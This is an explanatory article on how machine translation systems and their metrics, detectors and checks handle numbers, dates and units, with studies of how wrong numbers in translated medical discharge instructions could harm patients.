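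ACES also tests dates and units. In one date example, the reference has "November", the good translation has "Nov." and the incorrect one has "August". In a unit example, the reference has "100 feet", the good translation has "30.5 metres" and the incorrect one has "100 metres". A word-matching metric again favours the incorrect version, because it shares "100" with the reference. Amrhein and colleagues acknowledge that unit conversion was beyond the translation systems and metrics of the time.

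They score a metric by how often it ranks the good translation above the incorrect one, counting ties as failures:

τ = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong)

A score of 0 means that the metric was right half the time, and the share of pairs it ranked correctly is (1 + τ)/2. These are the results for the group of tests that includes numbers, dates and units:

| Metric | τ | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
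| BLEU | −0.420 | 29% |
| chrF | −0.137 | 43% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 0.016 | 51% |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.461 | 73% |
| COMETKiwi, which uses no reference | 0.493 | 75% |
| MetricX, the best version tested | 0.713 | 86% |

The group also includes wrong names, nonsense words and some invented content from real translations, so the scores don't measure number errors alone. They do show how much learned metrics improved in two years. The 2022 version of COMET combines the older design with a second model that also learned to label individual words as good or bad, which may explain part of its gain.

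BLEU did poorly on ACES, yet in the earlier experiment choosing with BLEU led to fewer number errors than choosing with COMET, because the alternatives were different. The earlier experiment had 100 candidates, and often one of them had both the right number and much of the usual wording. In ACES, the translation with the right number is often further from the reference's wording than the one with the wrong number.

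### Combining the two kinds of metric

Glushkova and colleagues tried to get the advantages of both kinds of metric in three ways:

- They took a weighted average of BLEU, chrF and COMET.
- They gave COMET the BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs.
- They labelled each piece of the translation as matching or not matching the reference, and trained COMET to use the labels.

They compared these methods with a version of COMET trained on artificial errors in numbers and names. One test used DEMETR, a set of about 31,000 English translations, each with one inserted mistake. Ordinary COMET scored the version without the mistake higher for 95.8% of critical errors, compared with 79.3% for BLEU. Adding BLEU and chrF as inputs raised COMET's result to 97.0%.

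The same change made COMET slightly worse at the mistranslation tests in ACES, lowering the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 59% to 57%. The share was 61% with the weighted average and 63% with training on artificial errors. These results don't measure number errors separately, but the ACES figures suggest that BLEU and chrF add little when the correct translation uses different words from the reference.

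Glushkova and colleagues chose the weights that made the weighted average agree best with expert ratings, which gave COMET 93% of the weight, chrF 4.5% and BLEU 2.5%. Tuning this way can give little weight to a metric that is better at catching wrong numbers, because catching them barely improves agreement if few of the rated translations contain any.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now also ask general-purpose language models to rate translations or mark their errors. These judges can follow an explicit rule about numbers. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, used three of them: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and a Qwen 3.6 model. They had instructions to record a major error if a reader would misunderstand the number, among other things, so good wording elsewhere in the passage can't make up for a wrong number.

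Averages can still hide such errors. The researchers behind *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT models rate 500 documents translated from English into Spanish. The models gave each document 1 to 5 points for meaning, fluency and completeness, and the researchers averaged each judge's scores. Suppose ten of the 500 documents contained a wrong number and a judge cut their meaning score from 5 to 3. The average would fall by only 0.04:

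10 × 2 / 500 = 0.04

Counting serious errors separately reveals problems that an average score can miss. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested translations of Galen, an ancient Greek medical writer, using BLEU, COMET and several other automatic scores, and experts also counted critical errors. For one text, 30 translated passages averaged 79.9 out of 100 in the experts' scoring but contained 57 critical errors of all kinds, almost two per passage.

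It is less clear how reliably language models find wrong numbers. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks, language models agreed with human annotators as well as the humans agreed with one another. But agreement was low in general, so matching human agreement isn't a high standard. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tests whether judges find the exact passages that experts marked, and gives separate results for major and critical errors. Those results are more useful for assessing number checks, but they still combine wrong numbers with other serious mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a separate score on numbers for the language-model judges of 2026 or the latest versions of MetricX and COMET.

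### Digit errors in translated training data

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat, gives a recent example of an average score that barely changes when digits are wrong. They translated English documents into 22 Indian languages to create training text for language models. For the 12 languages with the most resources, Google's Gemma 4 both translated the documents and scored the translations from 0 to 100.

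Some settings asked for Indian digits in ordinary prose but required the usual 0–9 in code, equations and web addresses. Gemma sometimes put Indian digits in those places too, partly because the prompt ended with an instruction that stressed Hindi digits. Removing that instruction had these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Digit violations detected | 1,012 | 607 |
| Documents with a violation | 95 | 79 |
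| Average quality score | 96.0 | 96.1 |

Violations fell by 40%, but the score rose by only 0.1. These violations weren't numeric mistranslations. A 5 written as a Hindi numeral in an equation still means five, although a Hindi numeral could break a program or a link. The example shows how insensitive an average score can be, but it doesn't show how a judge treats a wrong value.

This is partly because the violations were concentrated in a few documents. Affected documents averaged about 11 violations before the change and 8 after it, but only 16 more documents had none. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 documents, even a six-point gain for each of those 16 would raise the average score by only about 0.1.

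The judge also had trouble applying the rule about digits. It flagged legitimate mathematics when the prompt stressed the correct script, and missed real problems when the prompt was gentler. It may have done better with wrong values. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested it on translations with deliberate errors, including changed names or numbers, it was weakest on omissions and leftover English. But they don't give a detection rate for numbers, and they note that a model may be biased towards its own translations.

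### What developers optimise

A developer who relies on the average score has little incentive to fix wrong numbers. In the tests with human references, a changed number lowered the score from the 2020 version of COMET by 0.068, and a changed noun lowered it by 0.360. Correcting ten nouns would therefore add more to the total (3.6) than correcting 50 numbers (3.4). A version of a system that fixes those nouns would score higher than one that fixes those numbers, even if the texts are prescriptions.

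Such choices can affect a system gradually, as developers keep whichever version scores higher, or directly, because some training methods adjust a model to increase its score on a metric. Amrhein and Sennrich warn of both risks. In their experiment, using COMET to choose among sampled translations produced more number errors than the model's ordinary method of translating. They didn't train a system to maximise COMET, so the size of the effect in training remains unknown.

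Quality scores also determine which translations become training data. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat kept documents in those 12 languages that scored at least 75, either initially or after a rewrite. Suppose a judge deducts 5 points for each major error, a common weight in expert scoring. A document with five wrong numbers and no other errors would score exactly 75 and stay in the collection, so models would train on the wrong numbers.

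Developers could reduce these risks by reporting a pass rate for numbers next to the average score and rejecting any new version that lowers that pass rate. This would help them choose between systems, but finding the individual sentences with a wrong number requires a different kind of check.

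## Can a wrong number be caught before it reaches the reader?

The most direct way to check a finished translation for wrong numbers is to compare its numbers with those in the source. It needs no reference translation, so anyone who has both texts can check each sentence before passing the translation on.

### Comparing numbers by rule

A rule-based check extracts the numbers from the source text and its translation, normalises them (rewrites them in one common form) and compares them. If an English manual gives a machine's service interval as 30 hours and the German translation gives it as 300, the check flags the mismatch.

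*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) planted errors like this one in translated farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. Software multiplied or divided a number by ten, changed one digit, or swapped a unit, so that a tightening torque of 85 Nm became 85 N. A simple rule check caught the number and unit changes but also flagged harmless rewrites.

Comparing characters instead of values can easily cause such false alarms. "Fifteen" and "15" have no characters in common, so the software needs a list of number words for each language. To accept "15:00" for "3 pm", it has to add 12 to pm hours, except for 12 pm, which would otherwise become 24:00.

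Careless normalisation can also hide real errors. If the software simply deletes commas and points, the 9,756.001 miles that became "9.756.001 Meilen" in German will pass:

- 9,756.001 becomes 9756001
- 9.756.001 becomes 9756001

The software reads each number by the rules of the language it appears in, gets 9,756.001 for one and 9,756,001 for the other, and flags the mismatch.

Unit conversions need some tolerance for rounding. Two miles is about 3.2 km, so translating "2 miles" as "3 km" gives a number about 7% too low. With a 10% tolerance, the software would accept that translation, but it would also accept 16 mg for 15 mg. It should therefore allow a tolerance only where the unit has changed.

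Comparing two lists of numbers also misses numbers that have swapped places. Suppose "Take 2 tablets every 8 hours" becomes "Take 8 tablets every 2 hours". Both lists contain a 2 and an 8, but the daily dose has risen from 6 tablets to 96. To catch this, a checker must match each number to the word it belongs to, which requires a dictionary or a language model as well as rules for numbers.

### Correcting numbers after translation

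Number post-editing also replaces the numbers that fail the comparison. Tang and colleagues tested it on large units such as "million" and 亿:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads the source and the translation and lists the matching numbers in pairs, such as "72.2 billion" and "722亿".
2. Two ordinary programs, one for Chinese and one for English, convert both numbers in each pair to digits.
3. If the values differ, software replaces the wrong number with the right digits.

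They compared this with two changes to the prompt. One gave the model conversion rules (1 million = 100万, 1 billion = 10亿), and the other told it to work step by step, translating the numbers first. The table shows how Llama, under each prompt, translated the dollar amounts in their sentence about a company's finances.

| | Revenue | Net profit | Total assets | Cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
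| Chinese source | 1000亿 | 5000万 | 三千五百亿 | 134亿 |
| Correct English | 100 billion | 50 million | 350 billion | 13.4 billion |
| Plain request | 10 billion | 50 million | 35 billion | 3.4 billion |
| With conversion rules | 1 trillion | 50 million | 350 billion | 34 billion |
| Step by step | 100 billion | 50 million | 35.5 billion | 13.4 billion |

The rules corrected one of the three errors, and working step by step corrected two. Llama mislabelled the revenue in its working but gave the correct figure in its final sentence, so the steps a model writes out do not prove how it reached its answer. Post-editing would compare 100,000,000,000 with the 10,000,000,000 in the first translation and write the correct figure.

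Across all the large units in the test, post-editing did much better than either prompt. These are the pass rates:

| Model and direction | Plain request | Conversion rules | Step by step | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7B-MT, into Chinese | 60.7% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 94.8% |
| BLOOMZ-7B-MT, into English | 11.1% | 46.3% | 45.1% | 93.8% |
| Mistral-7B, into Chinese | 44.5% | 48.9% | 50.7% | 93.2% |
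| Mistral-7B, into English | 57.8% | 60.1% | 59.7% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, into Chinese | 74.3% | 76.8% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, into English | 87.3% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 96.3% |

For Llama's translations into Chinese, post-editing reduced failures from about 178 to about 30 out of 693. Pass rates ranged from 11.1% to 87.3% before post-editing, but were all between 93% and 97% afterward. The quality of the original translation made little difference to the final pass rate, because the model only had to find the numbers and a fixed program did the arithmetic.

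Post-editing has its own weaknesses. If the model doesn't list a number, it goes unchecked, and a number missing from the translation has nothing to pair with. If the model pairs the wrong numbers, the software may overwrite a correct one. The test also accepted plain digits, so "100,000,000,000 dollars" passed although "100 billion" is easier to read. Tang and colleagues note that a simple function could convert the digits back into large units.

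### Why a second test found the opposite

Kaye tried the same three remedies on dates, clock times and numbers between English and German, and post-editing performed worst. The second column of results is for prompts that named the regional variety, such as "German (de_DE)".

| Remedy | Variety not named | Variety named |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Formatting rules in the prompt | 53.3% | 53.8% |
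| Step by step | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| Post-editing | 26.9% | 28.4% |

The difference seems to come mostly from how each study built the post-editing step. Tang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to find the pairs. In Kaye's test, each model seems to have done this for itself, and the two SalamandraTA models couldn't. They kept answering with a version of the example in the prompt, and scored 4.4% and 2.3%. Excluding them raises the post-editing average to 42.7%, but the other three models averaged 66.2% without any help, so the SalamandraTA models explain only part of the failure.

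The conversion step probably explains much of the rest. Tang and colleagues used programs written for Chinese and English numbers, whereas Kaye describes using dateparser, a library that reads dates and times. Qwen3-4B's results from English into German fit this explanation only in part:

| | Plain request | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Clock times | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| Dates | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Numbers | 92.2% | 49.4% |

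Clock times lost no points, while numbers lost almost half of theirs. Value and format are scored separately, so numbers would score near 50% if most of them kept one point and lost the other. But dates did worst of all, even though a date library should handle them. Kaye's paper doesn't settle the matter, because according to the method section, fixed search patterns extracted the pairs, but the appendix includes a prompt asking the language model to extract them.

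The tasks also differed. Large units need a calculation, which a program does more reliably than a small language model. Most of Kaye's numbers needed only a different separator, and Qwen3-4B already handled those well without help, so post-editing could correct few numbers and could spoil many correct ones. Kaye's result therefore shows the risk of a badly matched converter more than it counts against post-editing.

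The gain from putting rules in the prompt is also less certain than it looks. Kaye compared four methods in pairs, which makes six comparisons. To allow for the greater chance of a fluke, the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by six:

0.05 / 6 = 0.0083

The gain from using rules instead of a plain request passed the significance threshold when the prompt named the regional variety (p = 0.0040) but not when it didn't (p = 0.0106), although Kaye calls the gain significant in both cases. The benefit also varied by task and model. TowerInstruct-7B's score for clock times into German rose from 20.5% to 51.3%, but its score for numbers fell from 74.0% to 67.8%. Qwen3-4B's overall average barely changed, from 78.86% to 78.90%.

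### Models that look for critical errors

Some checks use a model that takes both the source and the translation as input and classifies the translation as safe or unsafe to use. Researchers call this critical error detection.

The Conference on Machine Translation set a task of this kind in 2021. One of its five categories covered wrong, missing or added numbers, dates, times and units. The others were names, negation or sentiment, health and safety, and toxic language. The English–German pairs came from Wikipedia comments, and three people judged each pair, with the majority deciding. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, point out that the published data doesn't label the categories consistently, so researchers can't use it to calculate a reliable score for number errors alone.

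A newer test set has clearer labels. DeepL translated English sentences from 2024 and 2025 into German, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, inserted one error into half of the translations. The 1,000 test pairs include 100 with a wrong number, unit, date or time. Language models checked each test pair three times, and then people verified it.

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) compares detectors on both sets and on a third from 2022. The scores are Matthews correlations, which account for both missed errors and false alarms. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

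| Test set | Share of pairs with an error | GPT-4o, short prompt | GPT-4o, categories in prompt | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 task | 30% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 2022 task | 5.5% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe 2025 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version trained further on about 170,000 pairs, did best on the 2021 and 2022 sets. On SynCED, asking GPT-4o three times and taking the majority answer worked best. The best system in the original 2021 competition reached 0.55, according to Oksanen, so the later models had not overtaken it.

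GPT-4o probably did well on SynCED because planted errors are easier to find than natural ones and because the checking removed doubtful cases. Its having planted the errors itself is a less likely reason, since Llama 3.3 70B, which comes from another company, scored 0.96. The 2021 labels come from human judgements that Chopra and colleagues call noisy, and a detector loses points there whenever most of the judges were wrong.

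None of these results includes a separate score for number errors, but the overall SynCED score sets a lower limit on how many were caught. With 1,000 pairs split equally between right and wrong, a correlation of 0.97 allows at most about 18 mistakes. Even if all 18 were missed number errors, the three GPT-4o votes together would still have caught at least about 82 of the 100 number errors.

Smaller models do worse on numbers in particular. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough to run on a laptop. A hospital or bank could use such models to check confidential texts without sending them to an outside company. The two smallest models tested, with 350 million and 600 million parameters, mostly missed errors in numbers and names. Qwen 3-1.7B scored 0.88 on SynCED after further training, but averaged 2.4 seconds per sentence.

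Oksanen trained EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to check the farm manuals. It found most of the planted errors but was weak on units and on kinds of number change that weren't in its training examples. Rules don't have this weakness, since they compare 30 with 300 the same way they compare 30 with 47. Oksanen recommends keeping a fixed check of numbers and units alongside the trained model.

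Language models, at least those of 2023, also seem to make poor use of the source text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, found that GPT-3.5 and several open models often rated translations more accurately with only a human reference than with the source as well. This is a serious drawback for a check before publication, when there is no reference. Rei and colleagues found that access to the source helped a learned metric locate wrong numbers but made little difference for the other kinds of critical error they tested.

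Huang and colleagues also gave the models 50 translations, each with a critical error, and asked them to mark the wrong words. The errors included wrong numbers but not omissions. Llama 2 70B marked the whole error in 75% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 55%. However, fewer than one in five of the words the models marked were part of the critical error. Some of the others may have been smaller mistakes, since the researchers labelled only one error per sentence.

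### Why most alarms can be false

When errors are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sentences contain a wrong number, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct sentences. It would flag 90 sentences with wrong numbers and 495 correct ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All numbers right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
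| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is:

90 / 585 = 15%

Catching every error would raise the share of alarms that are real errors to only 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%, so a developer gains much more by reducing false alarms. Oksanen's checker had the same problem on real Finnish translations, where most of its alarms were false and came from normal Finnish wording.

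Results on balanced test sets hide this. The Matthews correlation is:

(a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of errors caught, b the false alarms, c the errors missed and d the correct sentences passed. The detector in the example would score 0.85 whether 50% or 30% of the sentences contained an error, but only 0.36 if 1% did. The different shares of errors therefore can't explain why models do so much worse on the 2021 set than on SynCED. A high SynCED score also doesn't guarantee few false alarms in ordinary use. A detector that scored 0.97 there and made both kinds of mistake equally often would catch about 98.5% of errors and wrongly flag about 1.5% of correct sentences. If 1% of sentences contained an error, only 40% of its alarms would be real.

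Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who checks only the 585 flagged sentences reads about 6% of the text and can find 90% of the errors. This is worthwhile if each check takes a few seconds, but not if an alarm stops a message to a patient, or if the reviewer gets used to false alarms and starts dismissing them.

If two checks both have the rates in the example and make their mistakes independently, acting only when both raise an alarm makes 77% of alarms real but catches only 81 of the 100 errors. Acting when either raises an alarm catches 99 errors, but only 9% of alarms are real. In practice, the two checks would probably make mistakes on some of the same sentences, such as those with an unusual unit, so combining them would help less.

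### What people can check

A bilingual reviewer can judge everything at once, but reviewers are scarce. Oksanen notes that a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers who also understand the machine, and that checking has become the bottleneck now that translation takes only hours.

People who can't read a translation can still check its digits against the original, unless the system has converted the numbers or written them in words or another script. Someone who sends "15 mg twice a day, call 555 0142" can look for 15 and the phone number in the Chinese text and catch a missing dose or an extra zero. But this check can miss a wrong separator. If the English decimal "9.718" is left unchanged in a German translation, the digits match, but in German it normally means nine thousand seven hundred and eighteen.

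Such people can learn more from a back-translation, a machine translation of the output into their own language. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* with 65 physicians who spoke English but no Chinese. Each saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They judged the sentences first without help, then again with one of two aids.

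The aid for 35 physicians was Google's translation of the Chinese back into English. The other 30 saw a quality estimate based on a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. It was a label indicating whether the translation kept the meaning, kept most of it, or missed significant parts.

The physicians with quality estimates made better decisions overall, on a measure that also counted their confidence. Those with back-translations were better at spotting the errors most dangerous to patients. One reason is that the quality estimates were too high. Bilingual physicians rated nine of the 28 translations as a moderate to life-threatening risk. Of those nine, two were labeled as keeping the meaning, five as keeping most of it, and only two got the lowest label.

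The experiment covered errors of every kind, not just wrong numbers. The researchers also chose sentences that were likely to be mistranslated, and almost a third of the translations were risky. If fewer were risky, a larger share of the physicians' suspicions would be false, as with the detector. All the physicians first judged the sentences without help, so any improvement over that round could come partly from a second look. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two aids.

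A back-translation can also hide an error by undoing it. Wang and colleagues found that commercial services sometimes left separators unchanged in both directions between English and German. Such a service could copy the English number 9.718 into German, where it means 9,718, and then copy it back into English, where it would look correct. Nobody has reported this exact case, but it follows from the errors Wang and colleagues found. Using a different service to translate back would lower the risk.

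Training the return translator on similar documents can make errors harder to catch. Oksanen trained a second copy of EuroLLM to translate the farm manuals back into English. Its translation-quality scores rose, but its output hid many planted errors that the version without this training had shown. The problem was worst where "must" had been weakened to "should" or "may". Manuals reuse a lot of text, and 69% of the passages in one test manual and 42% in the other appeared word for word in the training manuals. The model had probably learned the standard English sentences and wrote those instead of translating the altered text.

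### Which checks would stop a deliberate edit

Most of these checks compare the translation with the source, so they work the same way whether an error is accidental or deliberate. When Google turned "102°F" into "22°C", a rule-based check would have converted 102°F to 38.9°C and flagged the 22. It would also have flagged the missing "6pm" when a string of odd tokens made Bing drop the rest of a sentence. It would catch a departure time that changes in the source but not in the translation, as long as it compares the translation with the new source and not with the previous translation.

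Prompts with conversion rules offer less protection, because they only make errors rarer. An attacker can include the same rules in the search for an edit and keep trying until one works. Post-editing compares the source and the translation, but odd tokens in the source might stop its language model from finding a number. A trained detector is also a neural network, and an attacker with a copy could look for an edit that changes the number without being flagged. Chopra and colleagues didn't test detectors against such attacks in their studies. Fixed rules give an attacker no gradient to follow, but someone who knows the rules can try to cause errors they miss, such as two swapped numbers.

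Protection also depends on who checks the numbers. If a seller words a price so that a popular service mistranslates it, the seller won't want the error caught, and foreign buyers may never look at the original. The translation service or the buyer's own software would have to compare the translated numbers with the original.

None of these comparisons helps if someone changes the quantity in the source itself. If they change 15 mg to 50 mg in a prescription and the translation also has 50 mg, the two texts agree. Only a comparison with an untouched copy of the prescription would reveal the change.

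## What harm can a wrong number do in medicine?

Patients follow most written medical instructions at home, where no doctor or pharmacist is there to notice a wrong number. A hospital's discharge instructions, which patients take with them when they leave, may say how much medicine to take, how often and for how long, what temperature should bring them back, and when to come for a check-up. The errors in this table are invented:

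| Number | Correct instruction | Wrong translation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Take 15 mg | Take 50 mg | More than three times the intended dose |
| Frequency | Take one tablet every 8 hours | Take one tablet every 3 hours | Eight tablets a day instead of three |
| Duration | Take for 10 days | Take for 1 day | Treatment stops nine days early |
| Temperature threshold | Return if the fever goes above 38.9°C | Return if the fever goes above 39.8°C | A parent waits at home with a child who needs a doctor |
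| Appointment time | Thursday at 8 am | Thursday at 8 pm | The patient finds the clinic closed |

Most of these errors look plausible. A fever of 39.8°C is believable, though Google's "over 22°C" for "over 102°F" would puzzle any parent. A wrong dose or frequency can harm the patient every day until someone notices, while a wrong fever threshold can do harm only if the fever rises.

### A lost decimal mark

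Gaunt (2007), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, describes a child who needed phenytoin, a medicine for seizures. The pharmacy's label correctly said to give 1.3 mL three times a day. The liquid contained 125 mg in every 5 mL, which is 25 mg per mL, so each dose was:

1.3 mL × 25 mg/mL = 32.5 mg

Suppose that a translation of this label had lost the decimal mark and said 13 mL:

13 mL × 25 mg/mL = 325 mg

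The child would have received 975 mg a day instead of 97.5 mg.

That error is hypothetical, but a smaller overdose did happen. The physician had prescribed a weaker liquid, and a nurse had marked the mother's syringe at 5.8 mL, the right amount of that liquid. The pharmacy supplied a stronger one. The mother spoke only Spanish, and the pharmacist couldn't explain the change to her, so she filled the syringe to the mark and gave 145 mg three times a day. A few days later the child was nearly comatose and in intensive care, but recovered. The lost decimal mark would have led to a dose more than twice as large as 145 mg.

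A parent might question a dose of 13 mL because it wouldn't fit in a 10 mL syringe. If an error turned 0.4 mL into 4 mL, the dose would also be ten times too large, but it would fit.

Fractions can be as risky as decimals. Gaunt also describes a father who spoke English as a second language and read "4/5 teaspoonful" of an antibiotic as 4.5 teaspoons. He gave his three-year-old about 22.5 mL per dose instead of 4 mL, and after five doses the child had severe diarrhoea. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US organisation, advises writing the word "half" for half a tablet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP updates list of error-prone medical abbreviations*. That advice is meant for people reading the original and might not help a translation system, since number words had the lowest pass rates in Wang and colleagues' tests, though "half a tablet" is much simpler than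 the words they tested.

### What clinical researchers count as harm

Several studies of translated instructions use versions of a five-point severity scale that Chen, Acosta and Barry (2016), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, set out in full:

1. Dangerous to the patient
2. Impairs care in some way
3. Delays necessary care
4. Unclear effect on care
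5. No effect on care

Raters in these studies read a translation and judge what it could do to a patient, but they don't observe patients using it. A "harmful" translation is therefore one that raters think could cause injury.

The early studies tested Google Translate. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used it to translate 20 common phrases into seven languages. In 2019 and early 2020, they asked 20 bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, to explain each translation in English. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of 400 ratings, from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. In one instruction for patients in pain, the Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile".

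Taira and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*. Professional translators found inaccuracies in 8% of the Spanish translations and 19% of the Chinese ones, but potential harm in only 2% and 8%. These figures are out of date because Google has since changed its translation models.

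Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) made a larger and more recent comparison in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They divided 34 sets of instructions that doctors at Seattle Children's Hospital had issued in 2023 and 2024 into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated neural translation model, each translated the sections into four languages. The hospital's computing staff had preferred a dedicated model because they worried that a large language model might invent content.

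Two other translators per language scored the results without knowing which version was which. Each scored both versions of about half the sections. When a translator wasn't sure whether an error mattered clinically, two paediatricians decided. Martos and colleagues called an error "clinically impactful" if it scored 1, 2 or 3 on the severity scale. The table shows how many sections, and how many complete sets of instructions, contained at least one such error.

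| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Complete sets, machine | Complete sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The differences were statistically significant in every language except Spanish. Professional translators also made errors, and more than half of their Chinese sets had at least one that could affect care. The raters may have recognised some machine translations by their awkward wording, which could have made their ratings stricter.

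### How another study found no harmful errors from ChatGPT-4

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict those results. The researchers adapted four short sets of instructions from real ones, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and bleeding in pregnancy. They used the public September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate the instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language rated the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

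The raters found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations. The paper reports "a total of five" for Copilot and Google Translate, but doesn't make clear whether this means five each or five together. These errors involved diagnoses and abbreviations.

Both studies can be right, partly because the second is so small. ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, of 65 to 109 words in the original. If we treat them as independent, a tool that wrote a harmful translation 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 12:

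0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Vietnamese is the only language in both studies, and the Vietnamese results suggest that the two groups also had different standards for harm. The Vietnamese rater found nothing harmful from any of the three tools, so ChatGPT-4's quality can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both averaged 3.69 out of 5 in Vietnamese across fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity. Azure's Vietnamese translations in the Seattle study averaged 3.47 on the same four scores, which is not much lower, yet 41% of Azure's sections had a clinically impactful error.

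Martos and colleagues counted anything that could delay care, such as a garbled word for "limping" in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist. Wu, Mackey and colleagues scored harm on a separate three-point scale, where only the lowest score meant danger to the patient. A translation could have errors that Martos's Seattle raters would have counted and still be scored as harmless on that scale. The different texts, and the use of a single Vietnamese rater in the 2026 study, could also explain some of the gap.

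ChatGPT may not be safe in every language. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-4o, on 20 texts from a children's hospital in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations into six languages. In Armenian, the model scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, while professional translators scored 3.6. In Bengali, the two were about equal, at 3.6 and 3.5.

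*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, reports a similar pattern for ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate. At least 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, but both tools did worse in Russian. *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (Gotkine, 2024) describes an earlier study by Brewster's group, which found that Google Translate and ChatGPT did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable problems in Haitian Creole. Spanish translations did well in all of these studies, so a hospital that tests a system only in Spanish will learn little about the risk to its Somali or Armenian patients.

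### How many of these errors were numbers

The main results of these studies don't count wrong numbers separately, so their share of the harmful errors is unknown.

Nearly all the examples that the researchers chose to print are about words. Martos and colleagues illustrate their severity scores with six errors, none of them a wrong number, including a feeding tube that became a "test tube" and "changes in sensation" that became "changes in poetry". In the only example with a long number, the hospital's telephone number, the translation kept every digit. Taira and colleagues print no wrong numbers among their worst errors either. The raters in Wu, Mackey and colleagues' study mention no wrong dose or time in their comments, although one Albanian translation turned "dates" into "appointments".

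One of the six items in the pamphlet that Chen and colleagues tested contained a number, advising at least 30 minutes of physical activity on most days. On a severity scale where 5 means no effect on care, Google's translation of this item scored 4.67 in Spanish and 4 in Chinese. The lowest scores were 2.33, for the Chinese translations of two sentences about taking medicine, neither of which contained a number.

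This suggests that wrong words cause more of the measured risk than wrong numbers do, but it doesn't show that any particular number is safe, because instructions contain many more words than numbers. If each of the 148 Seattle sections had contained one dose and the system had got one dose in 20 wrong, about seven sections would have had a wrong dose. That is less than a tenth of the 77 Chinese sections with a clinically impactful error.

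The Seattle study may also have missed many of the numbers that matter. Martos and colleagues had good reason to concentrate on the text doctors write, but they left out sections that the hospital's software fills in automatically, such as the timing of follow-up visits. The study therefore provides little evidence about errors in appointment times. Anyone with the scored translations could improve on this with little effort by marking every dose, time and temperature and counting how many were mistranslated.

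### When "once" means eleven

The clearest numerical risk in translated medical text comes from the word "once", which means "one time" in English and "eleven" in Spanish. If software translates the rest of a label into Spanish but leaves "once" in English, a Spanish speaker may read a once-a-day dose as eleven a day.

Iman Sharif and Julia Tse studied such labels in the Bronx, New York City, where 44% of people spoke Spanish. They surveyed 286 pharmacies in 2007 and published the results in 2010. About three-quarters of the pharmacies provided Spanish labels, according to Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010), and nearly 90% of those used a computer to translate them. Sharif and Tse then generated 76 labels with 13 of the 14 programs the pharmacists had named.

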